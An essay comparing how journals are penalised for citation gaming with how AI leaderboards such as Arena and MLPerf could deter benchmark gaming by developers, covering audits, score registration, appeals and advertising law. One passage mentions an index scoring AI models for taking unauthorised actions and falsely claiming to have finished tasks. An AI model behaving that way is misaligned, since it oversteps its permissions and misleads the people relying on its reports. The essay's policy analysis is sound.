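The loss includes any part of the gain the offender must give up. Few editors or developers will calculate this, but the condition shows where a penalty is weak.

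### A journal and a model compared

The figures in this example are invented. A journal publishes 50 articles a year and charges authors $2,000 for each, which brings in $100,000. By doubling its impact factor through self-citation, it could earn another $20,000 a year. If Clarivate suppresses it, the journal loses that extra income and half of its usual income, or $70,000 in all. Clarivate checks citations before it publishes the new impact factors, so a suppressed journal never gets to advertise the inflated one.

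Suppose a new model is its developer's flagship for nine weeks. An inflated rank would bring in an extra $10 million over that time, with $6 million in launch week and $500,000 in each of the other eight weeks. If the leaderboard operator removes the model after five weeks, the developer loses four weeks of extra sales, or $2 million. Bad publicity and a short absence from the leaderboard cost it another $1 million.

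| | Journal | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 40% | 20% |
| Loss if detected | $70,000 | $3 million |
| Expected loss | $28,000 | $600,000 |
| Gain from gaming | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Loss as a multiple of the gain | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Does the penalty deter? | Yes | No |

The chance of detection is half as high for the model as for the journal, because the evidence is weaker. The two cases differ far more in the size of the loss relative to the gain, which is three and a half times for the journal and less than a third for the model. Even certain detection would not deter this developer, which would gain $10 million and lose $3 million.

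Much of the difference comes from timing. If the operator caught the model before launch, the developer would lose the full $10 million as well as the $1 million, so a 91% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, compared with only 29% for the journal.

Nobody knows how likely a journal or a model developer is to be caught. Clarivate suppressed about one journal in 1,100 in 2025, but most of the others were presumably honest. The threat to a journal is at least credible, since Heliyon's output fell by more than 80% after Clarivate put it on hold. Interruptions are expensive for large publishers too. Wiley lost $9 million in revenue when it paused Hindawi's special issues for three months, according to Retraction Watch.

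### Models don't last long

A journal that loses its impact factor for a year goes without one for a whole round of decisions by authors and libraries. Arena's changelog suggests that a year-long ban on one model would affect little of a developer's business, because newer versions soon follow. The table shows when Arena added successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to its text leaderboard, which may be some days after their release.

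| Version of Claude Opus | Added to the text leaderboard | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 26 November 2025 | – |
| 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | 72 |
| 4.7 | 17 April 2026 | 70 |
| 4.8 | 6 June 2026 | 50 |
| 5 | 27 July 2026 | 51 |
| 5.5 | 25 September 2026 | 60 |

The average gap between models is 61 days. At that pace, a developer would have three newer models on the leaderboard within about six months of a ban on the first. Some gaps are shorter. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 of Muse Spark joined the leaderboard for agents at intervals of 38 and 22 days.

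Arena's own penalty lasts only until it has re-evaluated the model, which takes at least 1,000 votes. In September 2025 the site was collecting over two million votes a month, according to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*. At that rate, a model that appeared in 1% of battles would reach 1,000 votes in a day and a half.

The obvious remedy is to penalise the developer instead of the model, as the ImageNet organisers did when they asked Baidu not to submit entries for a year. Suppose the invented developer launches six models a year, and an honest place on the leaderboard is worth $5 million to it for each one. A one-year ban would cost it $30 million on top of the original $3 million. The penalty would then deter gaming if the chance of detection were just over 30%, almost the same as for the journal.

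At the example's 20% chance of detection, the expected loss would still be only $6.6 million. A longer ban makes up for much of the weakness of removal, but not for poor detection.

A ban of fixed length would also affect developers unequally. Arena listed Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, 310 days later. A one-year ban might therefore cover one launch of Mistral's largest model but six of Claude Opus. An operator could set the ban in launches instead of months, though a developer might then release minor models to use it up.

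### Other scores to advertise

A suppressed journal can still cite its Scopus metrics, but they don't help an author whose university counts only impact factors. A model developer has more rankings to choose from. Besides its overall ranking, Arena has 12 leaderboards for particular kinds of task, from web search to video editing. Its policy does not specify whether a model removed from one of them must also be removed from the others.

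Arena also has rivals. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes from people in more than 100 countries. Another ranking, Design Arena, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. Constantin wrote in June 2026 that Arena had no direct competitor left after the start-up Yupp closed in March. That seems too strong unless "direct" is meant very narrowly.

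If Arena removed one of Meta's models, Meta could still advertise the model's place in a ranking run by Scale AI, a company it partly owns. Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary. A developer can also run tests itself and publish the results without anyone's permission.

Still, a few rankings get most of the attention. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena when they launch a model. If a developer cited only a lesser-known ranking, people would ask why it was missing from the best-known one, and its competitors would readily tell them. Having other rankings to cite reduces the harm of removal but probably doesn't eliminate it.

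### How much do people rely on leaderboards?

Suppressing a journal has consequences because of other institutions' rules, such as a university's criteria for promotion. In a comment on a Retraction Watch article, a reader asked what had happened to a food science journal whose impact factor had not been updated since 2021. The reader's PhD depended on the journal being in the Science Citation Index Expanded (SCIE).

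No comparable rule seems to oblige anyone to use a highly ranked AI model. The best evidence about how researchers choose models comes from *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), which reports interviews with eight computer scientists, three of whom worked on language processing. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study.

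Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews. Five of the eight barely knew that leaderboards existed, and one of those five had never checked a ranking. Only three described using leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some interviewees may have formed their opinions during the interviews.

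The sample is far too small to show what researchers in general do. The study recruited through one Canadian university, all eight participants were students or postdoctoral researchers, and some already knew the interviewer. Sadeghi and colleagues say that the results do not generalise. Company buyers, who spend much more on models, may behave differently.

The interviews are still useful as examples when considering deterrence. Several people waited weeks or months before trying a newly top-ranked model, which would reduce the value of an inflated rank in launch week. But people also tended to keep a model once they found one that was good enough, so a developer that won such users with an inflated score would keep many of them after the operator removed the model from the leaderboard.

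The participants also gave little weight to developers' own claims. One participant trusted colleagues most, then independent companies, and the developer least. If this ranking is common, self-published scores are a poor substitute for a place on an independent leaderboard.

Rankings can still influence people who rely on a colleague's advice, because the colleague may have looked at one. The three language researchers felt more direct pressure, because reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models. One said reviewers had asked for larger models than a university could afford to run. Reviewers in the other fields did not expect this. A model's rank might therefore affect whether it appears in language-processing papers but hardly matter in privacy research.

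There is even less evidence on companies. Zhang quotes a 2024 report by Scale AI, which found that 72% of enterprises developing AI systems ran their own evaluations. Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies think everyone else is testing models carefully. A company that runs its own tests is less likely to be misled by a ranking, though it may still use a ranking to choose which models to test.

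Whether removal deters developers depends more on their own opinion of leaderboards than on buyers' opinion. A developer that expects a high rank to bring sales will fear losing it, even if most customers never look at the leaderboard. Developers clearly care about rankings, since they cite them in announcements and pay Arena for detailed results. Meta's upheaval after Llama 4 suggests that embarrassment can also harm a developer far more than the operator's penalty does.

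### Who pays the enforcer?

Clarivate sells subscriptions to the Web of Science and Journal Citation Reports, mainly to universities and other research institutions. It does not charge journals for evaluating them, and it describes its selection process as publisher-neutral. Publishers also buy some of its data, so it is not fully independent of them financially. But most of its customers want accurate figures more than they want any one journal to do well.

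Any commercial pressure on Clarivate doesn't seem to protect large publishers altogether. In 2023 Clarivate suppressed four journals, one of which belonged to SAGE, a large academic publisher. Three months earlier, it had de-listed 19 of Wiley's Hindawi journals. A reader was therefore wrong to complain to Retraction Watch that year that Clarivate had acted only against obscure journals from unknown publishers.

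Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's users. Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Zhang describes AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as Arena's primary customers and lists the conflict of interest among the company's main risks.

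The conflict is made worse by how customers pay. According to Constantin, they pay for what they use rather than subscribing, so a developer that resented a penalty could stop buying almost at once. If ten developers accounted equally for the whole $100 million, offending one of them would put $10 million a year at risk. Arena also pays the developers for access to their models whenever visitors use them.

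Arena has made several public commitments to neutrality. In 2025, LMArena said that it would always be a neutral space. When it launched its paid service later that year, it promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, with "no preferential treatment", regardless of any commercial interest. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that when Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, it said that the world needed a neutral third party and that it was beginning to take on this role.

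These promises cover how Arena measures models, not how it would treat a paying customer that broke its rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has already accused Arena of policies that favoured a handful of developers, which the company denies. Outsiders would find it hard to settle such a dispute. Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard with the data it releases, but according to Zhang it releases no more than 20% of its preference data. Even the full voting data wouldn't show whether Arena had discovered an offence and decided to overlook it.

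Arena's defenders can reply that it sells trust. If the public stopped believing the ranking, developers would have less reason to pay for evaluations based on the same votes. Losing one customer could hurt Arena less than losing that trust. Arena also publishes results that its customers may dislike. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which measures failings such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top in the first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

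However, ranking a customer ninth is much easier for Arena than accusing it of gaming, because every ranking has a ninth place. Concern for its reputation also gives Arena the strongest reason to act when the public already knows about an offence, as with Llama 4 Maverick. If only Arena's staff had noticed, the same concern might tempt them to fix the problem quietly.

### The operator needs the developers

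Clarivate can count a journal's citations without the editor's cooperation, but Arena cannot test a closed model without access to it, because the model runs on computers that the developer controls or hires. A developer could respond to a penalty by refusing Arena access to its next model, which would prevent Arena from ranking it.

A boycott would seriously damage the leaderboard. In 2025, LMArena said that over 40% of its battles included an open model, so both models were closed in up to 60%. If two or three leading developers withdrew, visitors would lose some of the models they most wanted to try, and the ranking would be of little use to anyone.

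A leaderboard operator can download an open-weight model and run it without asking the developer. Enforcement might therefore fall more heavily on the most open developers. Once a company publishes its weights, others can easily check whether the listed model is the released one, and the company can't withdraw the model.

A boycott would hurt the developer as well. The developer would leave the top places to its rivals and lose the scores and data it gets from private testing. By April 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests.

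Arena could suspend a developer's private tests, which may be a stronger penalty than removal. Suspension would make the developer's next model harder to tune, whereas removal mostly affects a model that will soon be out of date. The developer would also lose its main opportunity to choose the best of many variants. But developers are Arena's customers for this kind of testing, so the penalty would probably cost Arena money too.

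### Who else does a penalty hurt?

When Clarivate suppresses a journal, authors who had nothing to do with the citations may lose credit for their papers, and they can't move a published article to another journal. Clarivate responded, in a comment to Retraction Watch, that nobody should judge a journal by a single metric. That is good advice for hiring committees, but job applicants can't make them follow it.

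Removing a model from a leaderboard harms fewer people than suppressing a journal, and harms them less seriously. The model still works as it did before. A business that has built a product on it may have to reassure customers, but can do so by demonstrating the product. Programmers who used the model don't lose credit for their work. Visitors trying to compare models are the most likely to suffer, because they lose a useful entry from the list.

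Removal could do readers considerable harm if the model is good. Suppose an inflated score puts a model first when it deserves to be third. Removing it corrects the error but leaves the third-best model off the list. A corrected score would serve readers better, if the operator could calculate one.

Banning a whole developer would affect more people than removing one model. The team that builds a company's video model may never have met the team that gamed the text leaderboard. A small company with one product could also fail to find investors without a ranking, while Google would still have its name and existing customers. The small company's staff would then lose their jobs because of a manager's decision.

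On balance, a leaderboard operator can impose a harsh penalty with less injustice to outsiders than Clarivate can, but removal is a weak deterrent for a related reason. Suppression hurts a publisher because authors depend on the impact factor and take their papers elsewhere when a journal loses it. If few people depend on a model's rank, removing the model harms few outsiders, but the developer also loses less.

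### Whom should an operator penalise?

It is not always obvious which developer is responsible for a gamed score. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it on a test's questions and upload the result to a leaderboard under a new name. The original developer had no part in this, although the new name may include its model's name. The uploader is responsible but may be an anonymous hobbyist who can open another account.

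Arena largely avoids this problem by listing only what it calls "first-party foundation models", though this rule also seems to exclude independent groups that honestly improve other people's open models. Arena still has to deal with outside companies that host models. In September 2025 it listed versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 that ran on the hosting service fal.ai, and gave them different names from ByteDance's own versions. Clear labels like these at least show whose version earned a score. In August 2026 Arena switched two other image models from fal.ai to their native service and updated their scores.

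Sometimes nobody intended to game the leaderboard. Clarivate's refusal to judge motive works well for correcting a score in such cases, because a leaderboard operator can withdraw a result without knowing why the model had seen the test questions.

Clarivate's rule is harder to defend when the correction also penalises the journal. In 2023 it suppressed Genetika, a Serbian journal, for citation stacking. Jelena Milasin, president of the Serbian Genetics Society, told Retraction Watch that the editors had never heard of the journal that cited theirs so heavily and had been "punished for something that was beyond our control". They had offered to retract 32 suspicious papers and blacklist the authors involved. Clarivate also suppressed an ICE Publishing journal that year. The publisher said the case concerned a single paper cited by two journals that Clarivate had since de-listed, but Clarivate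 rejected its appeal.

Genetika's editors could not choose who cited the journal, but they had accepted the cited papers. According to a reader's comment under the same article, a public list of 70 suspected paper-mill articles included 31 from Genetika and 17 from Caryologia, an Italian journal that was then on hold. Caryologia's editor, Alessio Papini, at first replied in the comments that authors were responsible for citation misconduct. After critics pointed out more examples, he rechecked the submissions he had, found other papers with absurd citations and rejected them. He admitted he had been "caught unprepared".

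Papini's change of practice is the best argument for ignoring motive. A penalty for carelessness gives people a reason to check things that they would otherwise leave to someone else. Criticism from readers may have influenced Papini as much as the hold did, but both encouraged the change. A developer that expected to lose its place on a leaderboard over accidental contamination would likewise have a reason to search its training data for test questions.

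Removal can deter a developer only if the developer could have prevented the manipulation. A developer can filter its own training data and read the records of its tests, but it can't control how strangers vote or what they do with a model they have downloaded. If an operator removed every model that received suspicious votes, a competitor could get a rival removed by casting such votes for it. A few thousand anonymous votes might be enough, whereas framing a journal would take published papers with named authors. Arena's practice of discarding abnormal votes without penalising the model is much safer.

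An operator could therefore ask who was able to prevent the distortion, which is usually easier to establish than intent. That would justify withdrawing a score, and perhaps removing a careless developer's model until it is retested, but hardly excluding the whole company for a year. Yet in the invented example only the year-long ban came close to deterring the developer, and a penalty that severe calls for evidence of deliberate gaming, such as the 30 accounts that Baidu's team used. Because Clarivate declines to judge motive, its approach is least useful to an operator considering the penalties most likely to deter.

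## What would a workable enforcement scheme for leaderboards need?

A leaderboard operator would need better ways of gathering evidence and a decision process that outsiders trust to justify a year-long ban. Arena's rules on removing models provide little of either. MLPerf, the computer industry's test of how fast machines run AI models, comes closer. Researchers have proposed other parts of a scheme since 2025.

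### How MLPerf checks its results

Chip makers and cloud companies enter their systems in MLPerf, and an industry consortium called MLCommons publishes each round's results together. MLCommons (2026) announced the results of a new training round in June.

Under the submission rules as they stood in 2024, entrants hand over their code and logs almost four weeks before publication, and their competitors then look for faults. Each entrant must review at least one other entrant, and the organisers pair those with similar numbers of results. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If the two companies can't settle the matter, a review committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, it votes, with one vote for each entrant. Companies may vote on their own cases. According to the rules, the committee "operates on balance of interests rather than by avoiding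 conflict of interest".

The committee can tell a company to correct its entry, move it to a division with looser rules or withdraw it. It may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the order of the results. It can also exclude a deceptive entry by a two-thirds vote. After publication, any member of MLCommons can challenge a result if correcting a fault in it would lower performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the challenge and, unless they reject it, appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

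MLCommons lets a company enter hardware that is not yet on sale, but the company must enter the finished product in a later round and do at least as well. Otherwise MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid. This resembles Arena's rule that the released model must be the one Arena tested, except that MLCommons measures the product again instead of relying on a written promise.

MLPerf also audits entries. Under Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the company's machine and checks that its hardware and software match the entry. The auditor then picks some of the tests, at random if they prefer, and repeats them. The new results should be within about 2% of the old ones. An audit takes at least four hours and sometimes several days. The phone version was stricter at first. According to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020),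 the organisers repeated every result on a phone restored to its factory settings, though they allowed a difference of 5%.

As one check, the auditor damages the AI model, for example by removing a layer. A machine that is really running the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers are still good, the machine is probably reading them from storage. The auditor can also ask for proof that the company's optimisations work on models outside the test. Intel would have struggled to give such proof for the compiler optimisation that SPEC rejected.

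MLCommons controls how companies advertise their results because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Under its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company that skips the review must call its result "unverified". AIwire (2025) used the label when reporting that an Nvidia system had produced nearly 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. A company that breaks the advertising rules has three business days to remove the material. MLCommons can then demand a public correction, refuse the company's future entries or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

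### What a rerun can prove

A leaderboard could copy some of these rules more easily than others.

| MLPerf rule | Does it depend on a rerun? | Could a leaderboard copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor repeats the test | Yes | On a fixed test; Arena would need new votes |
| A finished product must match its early result | Yes | Yes, with room for chance |
| Competitors inspect each other's code | No | Hardly, since developers would have to show rivals their models |
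| Companies label unreviewed results | No | Yes, if the operator owns the test's name |

Repeating a speed test with an auditor watching gives good evidence because a machine that was fast only through a trick will usually be slower. A contaminated AI model, however, will give the same memorised answers every time, so the operator needs new questions to detect contamination. Rerunning the same questions can still catch a developer that misreported its score or swapped the model.

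### Registering every test

Journals can't hide a year of poor citation figures, because the citations are on record. A leaderboard could create a similar record by requiring developers to register each test before they run it. Each entry would name the exact model version, the test and the score that will count. *SaltBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software, does this by fixing the comparison before the agent runs and recording any later change as a dated amendment.

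*The Leaderboard Illusion* similarly recommends that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. With the same spread of ratings as in the earlier example, picking the best of three gains a developer about 18 points, compared with 42 for the best of 27. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three, so the limit would achieve little unless Arena also published all the scores.

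Arena has not gone that far, and still lets developers test several variants in private.

The other recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* would make gaming less rewarding without penalising anyone. Arena would show visitors the pairs of models whose relative strength is least certain, instead of favouring well-known models. It would retire the same share of closed and open models, such as the bottom 30% of each group. It would also list all the models it retires, which it now does.

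A register costs little to run. The main objection is that rivals could learn about a model months before its launch. The operator could keep entries sealed until the model comes out, or for a fixed period if it never does. A more serious weakness is that developers can still build their own imitation of the test and try as many variants on it as they like.

### Scoring by the operator

Clarivate calculates every impact factor itself, whereas AI developers often report their own benchmark scores. A leaderboard operator that runs the tests itself can give every model the same questions and the same number of attempts. It must pay for the computing and, above all, keep the questions secret from the companies whose models have to answer them.

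The most detailed proposal is PeerBench, which *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) compares to a supervised exam. Contributors write secret tests and submit a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the test. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. PeerBench continually retires tests and publishes them so that anyone can check them, and it never uses a published test to score a new model. Contributors and reviewers put up a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

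With $q$ as the average rating of a test and $r$ as its contributor's reputation score, the test's weight in a model's total is:

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 0.7q + 0.3\min\left(2, \frac{r}{100}\right)\right)$$

A test with a rating of 2 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 has the maximum weight of 2.0. If reviewers rate the same contributor's next test at 0, it still has a weight of 0.6. So a respected contributor could use a mediocre test to help a favoured developer, at least until the contributor's reputation fell. Reviewers also earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which could discourage the one reviewer who notices a problem from reporting it.

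Wohnig and colleagues want models to run in a sealed environment where nobody can copy the questions. Their prototype instead sends the questions to the developers' own servers, and they acknowledge that a question could leak into a later model from the same developer. An operator can avoid this by running open-weight models itself, but for a closed model it would have to persuade the developer to hand over a protected copy of its most valuable product.

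Wohnig and colleagues argue that the fairest arrangement is to write the questions before any of the models come out, test all the models at the same time and never reuse the questions. PeerBench could do this in testing windows that open after one day, two days, four days and so on. But developers would have to wait for a window, and models from different windows would have answered different questions. The prototype therefore prioritises immediate scoring.

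Secret questions also give the operator a lot of power, because outsiders can't tell whether the questions favour one developer until the operator publishes them. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a board with rotating members from several institutions, and statistics on the topics and difficulty of each test. They propose covering the cost with modest entry fees and public funding.

### Random audits

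Clarivate can check every journal every year because counting citations takes little work. A leaderboard operator doesn't have the resources to examine every model as thoroughly, but it could choose some at random. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes random checks for research papers on AI safety. Conferences and funders would check a random sample of papers against the data and code that came with them. A lottery would choose which of the most important claims an independent team must try to reproduce.

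Authors would also publish hashes of their files, so that they couldn't quietly replace the files before an audit. They would have to disclose any special access, such as to a model that outsiders can't use. Applied to leaderboards, that rule would have required OpenAI to disclose its access to the FrontierMath problems.

Random selection lets an operator set the chance of detection. In the earlier example, a year-long ban would deter the developer if the detection rate were just over 30%. If the operator audits 40% of new models and the audits catch 80% of the gamed models they examine, the rate is 32%. But an audit may reveal contamination without showing that it was deliberate, which would make the developer's risk of a ban lower than 32%.

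Audits also work only if developers agree to them. Navaie points out that a laboratory that bears the burden of verification alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and suggests that conferences require verification for publication. A leaderboard operator could likewise list only models whose developers consent to audits. This is easier for a leaderboard that developers badly want to be on.

No one knows how well any of this would work. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was tiny, but it gives no sign that the field has much experience with audits.

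### From a notice to removal

Clarivate can choose between several responses, from an expression of concern to de-listing. A leaderboard needs a similar range, with stronger evidence required for more severe responses.

| Step | Evidence the operator needs | Closest measure for journals |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | A credible complaint or an odd result | Notice before a suppression |
| Public warning beside the score | A fall on new questions beyond the published threshold | Expression of concern |
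| Corrected score | A second fall on other new questions | Excluding citations to and from retracted papers |
| Removal until a retest | A distortion the developer could have prevented | Suppression or hold |
| One-year ban on the developer | Proof of deliberate gaming | None, since de-listing affects one journal |

The steps cost almost nothing, but an operator might never go beyond the first one when the developer is also a major customer. MLCommons' list of penalties leaves room for this because it doesn't match penalties to violations. An operator should publish in advance what evidence leads to which penalty, and explain any exception.

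### A public record and an outside appeal

A leaderboard could publish a record of penalties modelled on Clarivate's yearly list, with the old and new scores and the date and reason for each decision. MLPerf's committee, by contrast, keeps its deliberations confidential, and MLCommons deletes the private repository of entries after a later round. This secrecy probably makes companies more willing to show competitors their code, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee treats all entrants alike.

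Navaie proposes a public channel where anyone can report an error and see the reply. Rivals might use it to spread suspicion. An operator could check that complaints contain evidence before publishing them, though someone would have to read them all.

Clarivate requires appeals to be based on data, but it rules on appeals against its own decisions. A leaderboard should send appeals to people whom neither the operator nor the developers can dismiss. Universities could nominate statisticians for fixed terms, and a public body or a foundation could pay them. For decisions to withhold research material, Navaie suggests a second review by a new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, and the same arrangement would work for leaderboards.

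Such a panel would be slow to set up and might have few cases. Its members would need to see secret questions and confidential training records. The best experts may work for developers or hope to, so the operator would have to accept some members who know less about the latest models.

### What advertising law could add

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising under section 5 of the FTC Act. Its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is the most useful precedent here. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but that tests found it was only around 53% accurate on non-academic text.

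Workado settled, so no court ruled on the claims. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC. The proposed order required it to post a description of the evidence online within one day of making a claim.

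The same law could apply to a misleading benchmark score if a developer used it to sell a model. The strongest case would be one like Llama 4 Maverick, where the advertised score came from a different model from the one customers could download, though the FTC might still have to address Meta's disclosure that the tested version was experimental. A case based on contamination would be harder to prove because the developer did get the score it advertised. The FTC would have to show that the model had seen the test questions and that customers took the score as evidence of ability.

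Unlike a leaderboard operator, the FTC can compel a company to produce documents. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), reliable evidence for AI performance claims will probably have to include information about training and testing. That information could settle many disputes over contamination. The FTC also protects business customers (DLA Piper, 2026), and businesses are among the main buyers of AI models.

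It is less certain whether the FTC would want such a case. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the government, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review investigations and orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC nevertheless approved the Workado order a month later. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI and accuracy. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the statement treats secretly steering a model away from correct answers as possible deception. The statement covers answers rather than scores, but Sayyed (2026), in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, points out that it also confirms that AI products are not exempt from section 5.

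A complaint to the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, may be a more practical first step. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes a case that the division opened on its own initiative and closed in August 2026, about a fall-detection system advertised as more than 99% accurate. If an advertiser refuses to take part or comply, the division refers the case to the FTC, according to BBB National Programs, which runs the division.

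Advertising law could punish a serious deception, but too slowly to keep a ranking accurate from week to week. The Workado order took about four months to go from proposal to final approval, twice the average gap between versions of Claude Opus.

### European powers and outside auditors

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. These powers are for enforcing the EU's AI Act, which mainly covers safety, documentation and copyright. An inflated rank in an advertisement doesn't in itself break those rules, though national authorities can already pursue misleading advertising under consumer law. The Commission would have better grounds to act if a provider gave the Commission the same misleading result in documents that the Act requires.

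Six US companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. The agreement concerns internal safety controls, and the minimum standards are not due until January 2027. Unless those standards cover published test results, the auditors will have no duty to check benchmark scores. An auditor with access to training records could still help a leaderboard by confirming that a developer had removed test questions from its data, without showing the data to anyone else. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and many developers on the leaderboards, including all the Chinese ones, are not among the six.

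### Could developers enforce the rules together?

MLPerf's committee of competitors has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them. If the leading AI developers formed a similar committee and voted a rival off an important leaderboard, the rival could complain that the vote was an illegal boycott under antitrust law. Industry bodies can lawfully set common standards, but acting together to exclude a company is riskier when the rules are vague or the company has no fair hearing. It would be dangerous to copy MLPerf's rule that a two-thirds vote can exclude an entry that is "not of interest to the community".

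It would be safer for developers to submit evidence and the operator to decide. The committee would lose some of its authority, but a majority of large companies could not keep out a small one.

### One submission, from suspicion to relisting

Suppose a developer registers a closed model for a leaderboard of 20 models, all of which answer the same 2,000 secret questions. The model scores 88%, and the operator lists it second on day 1. On day 4 a customer reports, with examples, that the model does badly on similar questions. The operator sends the developer a notice and leaves the ranking unchanged.

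On day 6 the operator tests all 20 models on a reserve set of 2,000 questions. The suspect model's score falls seven points to 81%, while the others fall by one point on average. This six-point excess is well over the published threshold of 3.5, so the operator puts a warning beside the score. On day 8 a second reserve set gives the same result. The operator lowers the model's score from 88% to 82%, allowing for the harder questions, and the model drops to thirteenth place.

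The developer appeals, arguing that the reserve sets contain more legal questions, on which its model has always scored poorly. The panel's statistician compares the scores subject by subject and finds that the extra legal questions explain one point of the six-point gap. On day 22 the panel raises the corrected score to 83%, which moves the model up to eleventh. The remaining five-point gap is still above the threshold, so the panel upholds the rest of the decision.

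The developer then searches its records and finds that its servers had saved the questions when an earlier model took the test, and that an automatic process had added them to the new model's training data. This was careless, but nothing suggests it was intentional. On day 30 the operator removes the model until a retest and publishes the figures and the cause. If the records had contained an instruction to collect the questions, the operator could have banned the developer for a year.

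The developer deletes the saved questions, retrains the model and registers the new version. On day 55 it scores 84% on a third reserve set, and the operator relists it in ninth place with a link to the case record.

Running the tests would cost far less than replacing the questions afterwards. Twenty models answering two sets of 2,000 questions would produce 80,000 answers, which would cost $1,600 at two cents each. But testing closed models sends all 4,000 questions to their developers' servers, so the operator should then write new ones. At $50 a question, that would cost $200,000.

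The developer also kept second place for most of launch week, which in the earlier example was worth $6 million of the $10 million gain. The operator could have prevented this by testing the model on a reserve set before listing it. Every honest developer would then wait a few more days for its score, and the operator would have to buy new questions far more often.
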